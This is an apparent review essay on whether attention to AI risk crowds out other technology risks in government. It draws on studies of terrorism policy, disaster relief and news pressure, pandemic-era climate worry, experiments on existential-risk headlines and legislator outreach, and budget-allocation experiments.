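Speeches show only what leaders at the top of government pay attention to. Counts of US policymaking on terrorism better reflect the attention of specialists. Terrorists could use an aircraft, a pathogen or a computer network, and a different policy subsystem is responsible for protecting against each. If attention to risks with a shared cause rises together, the terrorist threat should have raised attention to many of these risks at once.

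In *Widespread Policy Disruption*, May, Sapotichne and Workman (2009) measured policymakers' attention, the volatility of policymaking and the involvement of federal agencies in policy subsystems that deal with public risks. Their data covered 25 years, including the attacks of September 11, 2001. The threat of terrorism disrupted only some of these subsystems. Policymakers paid attention to the threat in several, but that attention did not always lead to more policymaking. The agencies' involvement changed less than one might have expected after the huge reorganization that created the Department of Homeland Security.

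*Widespread Policy Disruption and Interest Mobilization* (2009), by the same researchers, examines interest groups in eight subsystems that the 2001 attacks had disrupted. Few new groups entered these subsystems and few existing groups moved from one field into another, though a shock of this size might be expected to cause such changes. May and colleagues suggest that policymakers wanted to reduce uncertainty and therefore turned to the groups best able to help them write and carry out policy. Policymakers would have already known most of these groups.

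Later work on congressional testimony helps explain why agencies changed so little. According to *Policy Regime Perspectives* (May and Jochim 2012), many agency leaders did not share the broad goal of "homeland security" and kept pursuing their own. Other agencies resisted when the new department encroached on their responsibilities, and state and local governments never became a strong constituency for it. But homeland security lasted, partly because contracts and grants gave many people a stake in it.

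Linkage raised attention in several fields after 2001, but the specialists largely went on with their own work. This is a milder effect than one would expect from the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which presidents and Congress impose change on many subsystems at once. If the same holds for AI and biosecurity, a president alarmed about AI-designed pathogens may secure a law and a new office while most biosecurity staff carry on as before. That would protect work on natural outbreaks but make it harder for two agencies to plan together for a risk that falls between them.

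The terrorism studies are less useful for measuring displacement because terrorism was a possible cause of many of these risks as well as a competitor for attention. Measuring what it displaced would also require tracking attention to unrelated subjects.

### Counts of attention to AI

Because AI has no major topic of its own in the codebook, researchers usually find AI documents by searching for keywords. Heonuk Ha, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, identified 204 AI bills in Congress from 2021 through 2024, 113 in the House and 91 in the Senate. Democrats sponsored about 70% of them. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), Ha reported few AI bills before 2021 and a surge after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

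Members of Congress introduced more than 30,000 bills and resolutions in those four years, so the 204 AI bills made up less than 1% of the total. Introducing a bill takes little effort, and a member can introduce one on AI and another on cybersecurity without having to choose between them. Bills start to compete for time when they need a markup or a vote, and very few of the AI bills became law. The number of AI bills is therefore a poor measure of the legislative time AI received, though it is a reasonable measure of how many members wanted to be seen working on it.

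Ha used a computer program to sort the bills into five groups by the words in their summaries, and then named the groups:

- technology and innovation
- government operations and content regulation
- research and education
- data and digital governance
- healthcare and human services

Ha chose to sort the bills into five groups, none of them specific to catastrophic risk. There may still be bills about it, because a handful on pathogens or loss of control would be included in a larger group. Republicans' bills leaned toward security and reducing risk, and Democrats' toward public welfare.

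State legislatures provide some evidence on whether economic trouble draws attention away from AI. In the same program, Chinnu Parinandi of the University of Colorado described a study of 181 state AI bills from 2018 to 2022, which found that states were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation or unemployment rose. This resembles the pattern in leaders' speeches, but Parinandi suggested a different reason, that legislators feared blame for policies voters thought would eliminate jobs. If so, they were avoiding AI rather than running out of time for it. The pandemic also raised unemployment and interrupted many legislative sessions in 2020, so a drop in AI laws that year could be due to the virus as much as to the economy.

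Legislators' interest in AI may come partly from the public. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared 4.9 million public Twitter messages with the hashtag "#AI" with 1,477 messages on AI from members of Congress, fewer than three per seat, all from 2017 through 2019. In a week when public messages rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their typical variation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more messages on AI, or 22% above their usual number. The effect of Congress on the public was only 2.4%. A second model, based on the order of events from week to week, also suggested that the public led Congress.

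The public led Congress on AI in general and on AI as a source of innovation, but Schiff found no clear effect for ethics or for competition with other countries. Ethics still grew from almost none of members' AI messages to about half, while it remained a small part of what the public posted. People who use the hashtag "#AI" are not typical voters, and many probably work in the industry. Schiff also warned that an outside event could have prompted both groups to post. Earlier research on 100 policy topics had found that the general public did not lead Congress, so AI, or the people posting about it, may be unusual.

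In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Academics led the debate, writing 31 of them, while politicians wrote 14. The researchers sorted the pieces by whether their main argument concerned risks that were concrete and present, risks that were hypothetical or existential, or no risk at all. Eleven were about long-term risk. A single mathematician wrote four of these, and politicians wrote none. Pieces on present risks increased most after the release of ChatGPT.

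Opinion pages are a limited measure of a government's attention, since editors choose what to print and a minister can work on AI without writing for a newspaper. Swedish politicians also had a reason not to take up the subject, because the European Union was writing the main law. An issue can look neglected in one institution when another is handling it.

In Germany, the press, parliament and a government consultation stressed somewhat different AI problems and remedies between late 2017 and late 2019, although the three debates grew more alike. This convergence is an early sign that a policy subsystem is forming, which should help keep attention on AI after public alarm has passed. Two years is too short to see whether attention lasted.

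These counts cover AI but not cybersecurity, biosecurity or nanotechnology in the same forum over the same years. Even where attention to AI rose very sharply, they therefore don't show whether attention to the other risks fell. Most of the counts also end by 2024, well before the alarm about AI in 2026.

### Overlapping risks and unknown causes

Giving each hearing or speech only one topic code can make it look as if one topic has displaced another. Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on pathogens in each of two years. In the second year, four are about pathogens that someone might design with AI, and the coder files those under technology. Biosecurity then appears to have lost four hearings to AI, although all ten were about pathogens. The same problem arises with a hearing on AI-run cyberattacks, or with a speech about competing with China in AI, which a coder could file under defense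 or international affairs, two of the topics that supposedly crowd out technology.

Keyword searches can produce the opposite error. If a hearing that mentions both AI and pathogens counts once for each, attention to the two risks will seem to rise together even if the witnesses spent only five minutes on pathogens. Schiff let a message count toward more than one theme, which suits a subject like AI, but the shares no longer add up to 100% and the entropy formula does not apply to them directly. A careful count would record every risk that a hearing covered and roughly how much time each received. This is slow, though easier for four technology risks than for everything a government does.

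Coding the hearings more accurately would still not show why hearings on one risk fell while hearings on another rose. Timing helps a little, because an effect cannot come before its cause, but people also act on what they expect. If a committee announces an AI hearing two weeks ahead, the public may start posting about AI before any member of Congress does, and a model based on timing would wrongly treat those posts as the cause of Congress's attention.

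## What natural experiments show about displacement

In a natural experiment on displacement, researchers look for an event that draws attention away from an issue but whose timing is unrelated to it. They then check whether governments or the public treated the issue differently. The Olympics, for example, do not affect how deadly an earthquake in Peru is. If earthquakes during the Games get less American aid than equally deadly earthquakes at other times, lost attention is the most likely reason.

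A natural experiment requires timing that is as good as random, but politicians can often choose when to act. *Media attention and strategic timing in politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2022) examined four decades of executive orders and found that US presidents were more likely to sign them just before days when other big stories dominated the news. A researcher who treated those busy news days as random would mistake the president's planning for an effect of the news.

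The event must also affect the issue only by taking attention from it. *Climate politics in hard times* (2020) used an oil price shock to study how members of parliament in an oil-dependent setting dealt with climate change. The shock made climate policy more costly in particular places, so members had a reason to change what they said about it even with unlimited time. The shock is therefore useful for studying how politicians handle trade-offs, but it can't isolate the effect of competition for attention.

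### Foreign disasters and the evening news

In May 1999, a storm reportedly killed 278 people in India on the same day a student shot six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. American network news covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. The US ambassador did not declare a disaster, and the victims got no US government relief. About a year earlier, when there was less competing news, the networks had covered an Indian storm of similar size, and the ambassador had declared a disaster two days later. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tests whether these two storms were part of a pattern.

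"News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief" examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. US television networks covered about 10% of them, and the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, part of the US government's aid agency, gave relief in 19%. Relief required a declaration, usually by the US ambassador to the country. For most of the period, a declaration allowed the embassy to spend up to $25,000, and it could lead to much more aid.

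Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would not isolate the effect of coverage on aid. Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, and officials who already plan to help may alert the press. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two factors that changed the coverage without changing the need for aid, which economists call instruments. These were a measure they called news pressure and the dates of the Olympics.

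News pressure is the number of minutes the typical network spends on its first three news segments in a day. A major story raises the number and leaves less of a half-hour broadcast for other news. On October 3, 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, news pressure was 16.5 minutes, about twice the usual level, and NBC covered only the verdict. The researchers averaged news pressure over the 40 days after each disaster.

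The study also used the Olympics as an instrument because the Games fill a lot of news time, about 3.6 network stories a day, on dates unrelated to foreign storms. The Games are not held every year, so their effect is easier to separate from that of the seasons. Neither instrument was related to the number of people a disaster killed or affected, as expected if their timing was as good as random.

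When news pressure was 2.4 minutes higher, a difference of two standard deviations, a disaster was 4 percentage points less likely to make the news and 3 points less likely to receive relief. During the Olympics, coverage was 5 points less likely and relief 6 points less likely. To have the same chance of relief, a disaster at the highest news pressure in the sample needed almost six times as many deaths as one at the lowest. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many as one on an ordinary day. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion accidentally reverses the highest and lowest news pressure, but the estimates leave no doubt about the direction.)

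These figures also give a rough estimate of how much a news story affects relief. If busy news removes four stories and three relief decisions per 100 disasters, each lost story reduces the number of relief decisions by about 0.75. With fuller controls, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that coverage raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points. The standard error was 25 points, so the true effect could be far smaller.

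Even the central estimate applies only to disasters that make the news when little else is happening but not otherwise. Coverage could not have changed the outcome for the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake, which was certain to get American relief, or for many small floods, which were certain not to. Across all disasters, the researchers thought coverage was unlikely to raise the chance of relief by more than about 16 percentage points.

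News coverage is probably the main reason relief falls during big events, but Eisensee and Strömberg go too far in calling it "the only plausible explanation", because such events may also distract officials directly. When they dropped the Olympics that had caused political disputes (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), the effect on relief was just as strong. When they dropped the busiest third of news periods in each year, the estimates were similar or larger, but the one linking news pressure to relief was no longer statistically significant. Using the Olympics alone, they estimated that a story raised the chance of relief by 110 percentage points, which is impossible. That may be noise, but it is also what one would expect if the Games reduced relief in some way other than through the news.

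The office that gave the relief existed for this purpose and had the authority to act fast, but its work still depended on what was on television, probably because the ambassador, a generalist, made the first decision. Specialists who work steadily on a risk may still have to wait for a busy senior official to notice it.

Attention to one disaster did not always displace attention to another. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to make the news if the networks had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. The earlier coverage seems to have drawn attention to the later disaster, although Eisensee and Strömberg caution that viewers may instead have been more interested in disasters at the time.

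The networks also favored sudden disasters over slow ones. For every person killed in a volcanic eruption, almost 39,000 had to die in a food shortage for it to have the same chance of coverage.

### Votes in Congress when the public looks away

Members of Congress also behave differently when the public is distracted. Kaplan, Spenkuch and Yuan (2018), in *Natural Disasters, Moral Hazard, and Special Interests in Congress*, studied the House around the time of 200 sizable natural disasters in the United States from 2005 to 2017. They compared each member's votes with the wishes of the groups that had given the member the most money, using 1,525 bills on which at least one interest group had declared a position.

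Politics normally took up about 30% of the evening news on the three main networks. On the day of a disaster, it lost about 0.6 minutes of a half-hour broadcast, and coverage returned to normal after about three days. The loss was much larger when Superstorm Sandy struck in October 2012, little more than a week before a presidential election. Politics coverage was then about 4.5 minutes, or half, below normal.

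Members voted with their main donors' side 81% of the time overall. Groups give to politicians who already agree with them, so this alone does not show that money buys votes. But the coefficient linking donation size to votes rose from about 0.020 on ordinary days to about 0.055 on the day of a disaster and 0.045 the day after, then began to return to normal. The pattern also held for members from states the disaster had not touched, so local damage does not explain it.

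The House did not noticeably change its agenda. Kaplan and colleagues found no sharp change in the number of votes on final passage, and members did not start talking more about disasters in the immediate aftermath. Leaders do not seem to have saved up controversial bills either, since the bills that came to a vote had no more interest groups or money behind them than usual. However, the votes went better for donors than they otherwise would have.

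The size of the effect is a little surprising, given that the average disaster reduced political airtime by about half a minute. Kaplan and colleagues treat the drop in news coverage as a sign of a wider loss of scrutiny, including in local papers and in conversation. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Roll-call votes also stay on the public record, and a rival can bring them up at the next election.

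Patrick Balles, Ulrich Matter and Alois Stutzer independently studied the same question at about the same time. According to Kaplan and colleagues, they used nearly the same data and similar models, and their main result was virtually the same. Because the data overlap so much, the agreement is a good check on the analysis, but the two studies are not separate pieces of evidence. Kaplan and colleagues added a direct measure of news coverage and left out man-made disasters such as mass shootings, because a shooting can lead gun groups to change their position on a bill as well as distract the public.

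For technology policy, this suggests that counting laws could miss some of the harm from competition for attention. An AI bill might pass on schedule while a hurricane dominates the news, but members might be slightly more likely to vote as their donors want. That would weaken oversight if the donors opposed regulation and strengthen it if they wanted more.

### The pandemic and the finite pool of worry

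The COVID-19 pandemic took up far more attention than any storm, and for much longer. Psychologists used it to test three ideas about how people respond to several threats at once. According to the finite pool of attention hypothesis, people who give more attention to one threat give less to others. The finite pool of worry hypothesis applies the same idea to emotion, so people who worried more about a virus would worry less about the climate. Affect generalization is the opposite prediction, that worry about one threat makes people worry more about others.

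Before the pandemic, the evidence for a finite pool of worry was thin. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) identifies only one earlier direct test of the hypothesis, from 2004. In that study of only 14 farmers, those who saw a forecast of a very dry spring became more concerned about the climate and less concerned about other risks than those who did not. Affect generalization goes back to a 1983 study in which people who perceived more risk from one threat came to see more risk from others.

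Attention to climate change clearly fell during the pandemic. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, searched about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before March 2020 to 0.064% over the next six months. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, found that Americans' sharing of climate links on Facebook dropped by 80% in the spring of 2020 and recovered only briefly, during that autumn's wildfires and droughts.

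The British figure measures only a share of attention, but the absolute number of climate tweets also fell. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh, political scientists at Stony Brook University, counted about 8 million tweets that mentioned "climate change" in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022). The count fell even though the number of users grew. Climate tweets were fewer when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher, even after the researchers accounted for media coverage, natural disasters and politics.

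Competition for attention explains only part of this. Climate activists had held mass protests in 2019, and the lockdowns stopped most large gatherings, so people had less climate news to post about. The pandemic is therefore a less clean natural experiment than the Olympics.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2020), in *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*, collected 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles from six cities in the United States, Italy and China. When attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to the economy and unemployment rose. One would expect attention to problems with a shared cause to rise together, and the pandemic was putting people out of work.

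Worry about climate change followed a different pattern from attention to it. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that worry about climate change did not decrease as worry about COVID-19 increased. Some people saw the two threats as related, but that did not fully explain why the worries rose together.

Evensen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after surveying the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when the country was still largely in lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about the seriousness of climate change did not change significantly. The average answer to the fourth, about the threat to respondents' own families, fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

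Smirnov and Hsieh disagreed because they found less fear and anger in tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) extended the analysis to nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It measured emotion with three word lists and again found less fear and anxiety during surges of the virus. The association was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years.

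The surveys are more convincing on this point. Word lists measure how people write, and the mix of people writing about the climate may have changed. If the most anxious users switched to posting about the virus, climate tweets would become calmer without anyone worrying less. Evensen and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying the same people over time, although they asked how serious and real climate change was, which is not quite the same as how much people worried. Worry may still be limited in other circumstances. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that climate worry falls during armed conflicts, but describes the overall evidence as mixed.

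Affect generalization has not done much better under a direct test. Ekinci and Van Lange ran two experiments in Britain in May 2021, with 402 and 400 participants. Some read a frightening article about COVID-19 and the rest read about the history of doors. The frightening article raised anxiety by 11 points on a 100-point scale in one experiment and about 16 in the other. But it did not change how much of a possible £10 bonus people offered to a climate or refugee charity, or whether they intended to help. People who felt personally closer to the pandemic did offer more, but the researchers had not assigned that closeness at random. The control group was also living through the pandemic, which would have made any effect harder to detect. Researchers have since run a similar test on whether warnings of existential risk from AI reduce concern about its immediate harms.

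How high people rank a problem may matter more to governments than how much they worry about it. *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?* treats concern about climate change and the priority of environmental issues separately. A voter can be as worried about the climate as ever and still want ministers to deal with the virus first.

### From storms and viruses to technology risks

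None of these studies observed legislators choosing between two technology risks. The disaster study comes closest to showing that competition for attention can reduce government spending on an issue, and it found the effect mainly in borderline cases. By analogy, officials might overlook a near miss at a laboratory during a crowded news week, but they would be very unlikely to miss an outbreak that had already killed thousands.

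The Olympics and a foreign storm are also unrelated, while AI, biosecurity and cybersecurity overlap. News about AI models that can help design pathogens is partly news about biosecurity, so attention to the two may rise together, as it did for the pandemic and unemployment. Nanotechnology is less connected to current fears about AI and would be more likely to lose attention. The disaster study therefore probably overstates how much news coverage biosecurity would lose to AI.

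This evidence could understate the loss of officials' time. An ambassador needs little time to declare a disaster, and the Olympics took up few working hours at the State Department. A law on screening DNA orders takes committee staff months of work, and a surge of AI bills could occupy the same people. The House votes also help little here, because leaders had usually scheduled them before the disaster struck, and comparing votes in the days around a storm can't detect bills that nobody had time to draft.

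A better test would start with an event that raised attention to AI without changing the danger from pathogens, such as an unexpected court ruling on AI and copyright. Researchers could then check whether committees that handle both subjects postponed biosecurity hearings over the following months while committees that handle only biosecurity carried on. But such events are rare, and a committee may hold only a few biosecurity hearings a year. Eisensee and Strömberg's estimates had wide margins of error even with data on more than 5,000 disasters.

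## What survey and field experiments show

Researchers can study attention through experiments instead of waiting for coincidences such as an earthquake during the Olympics. They choose at random who gets a message, then compare those people with others who did not get it. If the groups are large, a difference between them is very likely due to the message. But the message is usually brief, such as a few headlines or a single email, and most participants are members of the public rather than officials.

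### The distraction argument

Critics of warnings about AI catastrophe often say the warnings distract from the harm AI already does. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes several versions of this argument. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the warnings as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that companies use the warnings to look responsible and so face less pressure over present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in which *Nature*'s editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

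The argument is that people might worry less about biased hiring software after reading about human extinction, and that governments might spend less time and money on the problem.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks draws people's attention away from its present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about present harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

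Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The headlines about catastrophe raised ratings of AI's capability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table gives the estimated effect of the same headlines on ratings of AI's immediate harms. A dash means the article gives no estimate.

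| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold, three or four would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

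The 0.42 fall in perceived impact is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. People in that experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than catastrophic ones.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about catastrophe do not make people much less concerned about present harms. It does not rule out a small effect, or a larger one from months of news coverage. Hoes made a suitably limited claim in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The result also fits the pandemic surveys, in which worry about the climate persisted while worry about the virus rose.

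### From concern to priorities

Participants in these experiments could give every risk a high rating, but a committee with 40 hearings a year has to divide them among risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

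People can be concerned about a risk and still give it a low priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, cite polls in which around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. But when about 10,000 people in five countries ranked problems in a June 2025 survey, AI came below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to move people to action, and messages about existential risk had the least. If this is right, warnings of catastrophe are unlikely to crowd out other AI issues in public debate. The researchers work for organizations that want to mobilize the public. They collected their data before the alarm about AI in 2026, so the order may have changed.

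Experts' answers also seem to depend on whether they have to choose among risks. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 risks by severity, but eighth when the experts had to name the three risks that most concerned them. Part of the gap may arise because they rated severity only for risks in their own field but chose their top three from the whole list.

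In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), AI agents negotiated on behalf of simulated people. The agents first drafted general statements of AI policy, and they always agreed in the earliest possible round. Outcomes varied more when the researchers gave them a fixed budget to divide among four priorities. Conversations between AI models are weak evidence about human politics, but the result shows how easily a task without a fixed budget can hide disagreement.

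A legislature's priorities can also change when its members' concerns do not. A committee chair might be as worried as ever about biased hiring software but hold a hearing on AI-designed pathogens instead, because party leaders asked for one or an expiring law needed renewal. An issue could also keep getting attention as members' concern fell, if the specialists in its policy subsystem kept working on it.

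The distraction experiments also compared risks from a single technology, AI. Someone who becomes alarmed about AI in general may well rate all its harms as worse, but their concern about ransomware or laboratory leaks could rise or fall. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants how important other social issues were, which comes closer to testing whether concern about one risk displaces concern about others, but their article focuses on the ratings of AI.

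### Getting a busy legislator to click

In late 2021, researchers tested what gets the attention of officials themselves. Working with a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed about 7,300 American state legislators, nearly all of them, as Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe. Each legislator received one of six emails, chosen at random. The emails were of three kinds:

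- a story about AI, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error, or growing competition between the United States and China
- neutral expert information about AI, with a fact sheet
- basic background on the think tank and a link to its website, which served as the control

All the legislators could also sign up for a webinar on AI. The researchers counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

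Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those who received only the background. This increase is relative, so if 50 of every 1,000 legislators had responded to the background email, 65 would have responded to a story. Expert information worked about as well as a story. Whether an email stressed economic and geopolitical effects or social and ethical ones made little difference.

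This is somewhat encouraging for people trying to draw attention to a neglected risk, because a good story is much easier to produce than a body of technical evidence. Risks that have not yet harmed anyone lack a case like Williams's arrest, but a story about rivalry with China doesn't need a victim, and biosecurity advocates could tell a similar one.

Legislators in better-resourced legislatures also engaged much more. Some state legislatures meet for only about a month a year, while others have large full-time staffs. Legislators in states with no AI law were more likely to respond than those in states that already had one. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures that most need outside information may be the least able to take it in. A legislature with more agenda capacity can probably look into a new risk without dropping an old one as quickly.

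The experiment did not test competition between issues. Every email came from an AI organization, and nobody recorded what a legislator or aide put aside to read it. Clicking on an AI fact sheet also takes only a few seconds, whereas drafting an AI bill may leave an office with no staff for a bill on hospital cybersecurity.

### How AI became partisan in the states

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a follow-up survey that asked the same legislators what they thought about AI. The survey received answers from 129 legislative offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and people who answer a survey on AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, so it is hard to say how typical the respondents were.

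Among those who answered, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. About 73% considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties disagreed more about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% chose formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of increasing the government's expertise in AI, one of the resources oversight most needs.

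Views of particular uses varied even more. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans, but the parties hardly differed on self-driving cars. Jacobson and colleagues argue that a new issue becomes partisan through the way people define the problem, the policy tools they propose, the groups that take part, and the policy subsystem where the issue ends up. They followed these through four state debates:

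- Idaho, 2019: A bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first required proof that it was free of bias. When legislators objected, its sponsor settled for making the data public, and the bill passed unanimously.
- Illinois, 2019 and 2021: Both parties backed a law requiring employers to tell job applicants when AI would analyze their video interviews. Some Republicans opposed a later amendment that made certain employers report applicants' race.
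- Colorado, 2021: A bill on discrimination in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups, and passed on a party-line vote.
- Colorado, 2022: A bill restricting facial recognition won some Republican votes. It covered schools as well as the police, and six academics supported it.

Jacobson and colleagues call the sponsors' approach "subsystem shopping". AI had no subsystem, so its advocates could take it to whichever existing one was most likely to agree. This complicates the prediction that a risk without a subsystem loses attention most easily, because its advocates can approach many committees.

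They may have to change the issue to fit. The Idaho bill got legislative time as a matter of criminal justice and government transparency, and the concern about racial bias largely dropped out. None of the four debates was about engineered pathogens or loss of control. An AI catastrophe bill would probably do best in the national security subsystem, where it would compete with cybersecurity and biosecurity bills for the same members' time.

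Once an issue becomes partisan, it uses more floor time in the US Senate because its bills are less likely to pass by unanimous consent. Growing disagreement over AI could therefore leave less floor time for other technology risks, even if the number of AI bills stayed the same.

Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law between 2019 and 2022. Partisan conflict may have stopped other bills before they became law, and those would be the best cases for learning how much such conflict hurts an issue's progress.

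### Attention in simulation games

A government's attention is hard to observe over ten years, but a game can simulate that period in an afternoon. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game they ran between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies, which compete to develop advanced AI. Each team can take only two policy actions per turn, a limit the designers set to make attention scarce.

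In some games, governments took strong action on AI safety early and then turned to other goals. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think real governments might also become complacent after a firm first response, and return to AI safety only after a serious accident. This matches Kingdon's view that a policy window can close because officials feel they have dealt with the problem. More often, though, governments in the games were slow to act, and AI developed faster than their policies.

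This is very weak evidence about real governments. The researchers say only that attention "sometimes" moved away, and do not count the games in which it did. Their findings come from the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and wrote the article. They filled in forms after only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to, and a busy senator would probably lose interest sooner than they did.

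The rules also produced part of the result. Governments had only two actions per turn, so any action they spent on something else left fewer for AI. The games would be more useful if the organizers randomly gave some teams two actions per turn and others four. Scarcity would be the likelier cause of the drift if the teams with four kept working on AI safety after their first response, and complacency would be likelier if they dropped it as quickly as the teams with two.

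### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have made legislators or officials choose between AI, cyber and biological risks with a fixed amount of time or money. Two studies come close, one in the risks it covers and the other in its participants.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, had members of the public divide a hypothetical $100 million among three possible catastrophes. The aim was to survive all three, so the quantity to maximize was a product:

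S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Here s is the chance of surviving a risk with no extra money, v is the share of the budget it receives, and a is how much that chance would rise if it received the whole budget. A risk deserves more money if the money raises the chance of surviving it by more, or if that chance starts lower. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%. Raising the first to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% (9% of 40%), while raising the second to 80% makes it only 3.2% (4% of 80%).

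Suppose the chances of surviving three risks are 90%, 80% and 60%, and spending the whole budget on one of them would raise its figure by 5, 10 or 20 points respectively. Spending everything on the third is best, because it gives a 58% chance of surviving all three, compared with 51% for an even split.

In the first experiment, 783 Americans spread the money more evenly than they should have. Their allocations had an average entropy of 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations and 1.10 for an even split among the three risks. They also paid too little attention to how low the starting chances of survival were.

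If officials also tend to split money evenly among risks, adding a fourth risk to a list of three would cut the funding for each of the original three by a quarter, however dangerous the new risk was. Elga and colleagues did not test this, since they never added a risk partway through their study. Their formula also treats every disaster as equally final, which is wrong for most cyberattacks, so an even split among real technology risks is not always a mistake.

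The other study, *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants* (Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025), recruited 929 senior Pakistani civil servants during training for promotion. Each chose two priorities from a list of nine, which included education, health and climate change but no technology risks. They then divided a hypothetical budget between the two up to ten times, as the cost of making progress on each changed.

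The researchers wanted to know whether officials saw their priorities as substitutes or complements. They fitted each person's choices to a standard formula from economics:

u = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this formula, x and y are the amounts of the two priorities the budget buys, α is the weight on the first, and ρ measures how readily the official would trade one for the other. If ρ is positive, the official shifts money toward whichever priority becomes cheaper. If ρ is negative, the official spends a smaller share on the cheaper priority and puts the savings into the other to keep the two amounts in balance.

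About 81% of the officials treated their two priorities as complements. If testing AI models became cheaper, an official who saw AI and cybersecurity this way would spend some of the savings on cybersecurity.

But the officials had already picked the two priorities they cared about most, and the other seven got nothing. Displacement is more likely when officials choose their priorities than when they divide money between them. Naseer and colleagues did not test whether an alarming event would change which two priorities officials picked.

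The missing experiment could combine the two designs. Committee staff would divide 40 hours among AI, cybersecurity, biosecurity and all other work. Before doing so, a randomly chosen third would read a briefing on a new danger from AI, another third would read the same briefing with an added page on how AI could help someone design a pathogen, and the rest would read about something unrelated. If the first briefing added six hours to AI, the researchers could see whether those hours came from biosecurity or from unrelated work such as highway bills. The second briefing would test whether linking AI to biosecurity protects biosecurity's hours or even adds to them.

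Finding enough officials would be difficult. If only 129 took part, as in the state survey, each group would have 43 people. If their answers typically varied by about five hours, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of three hours or more.
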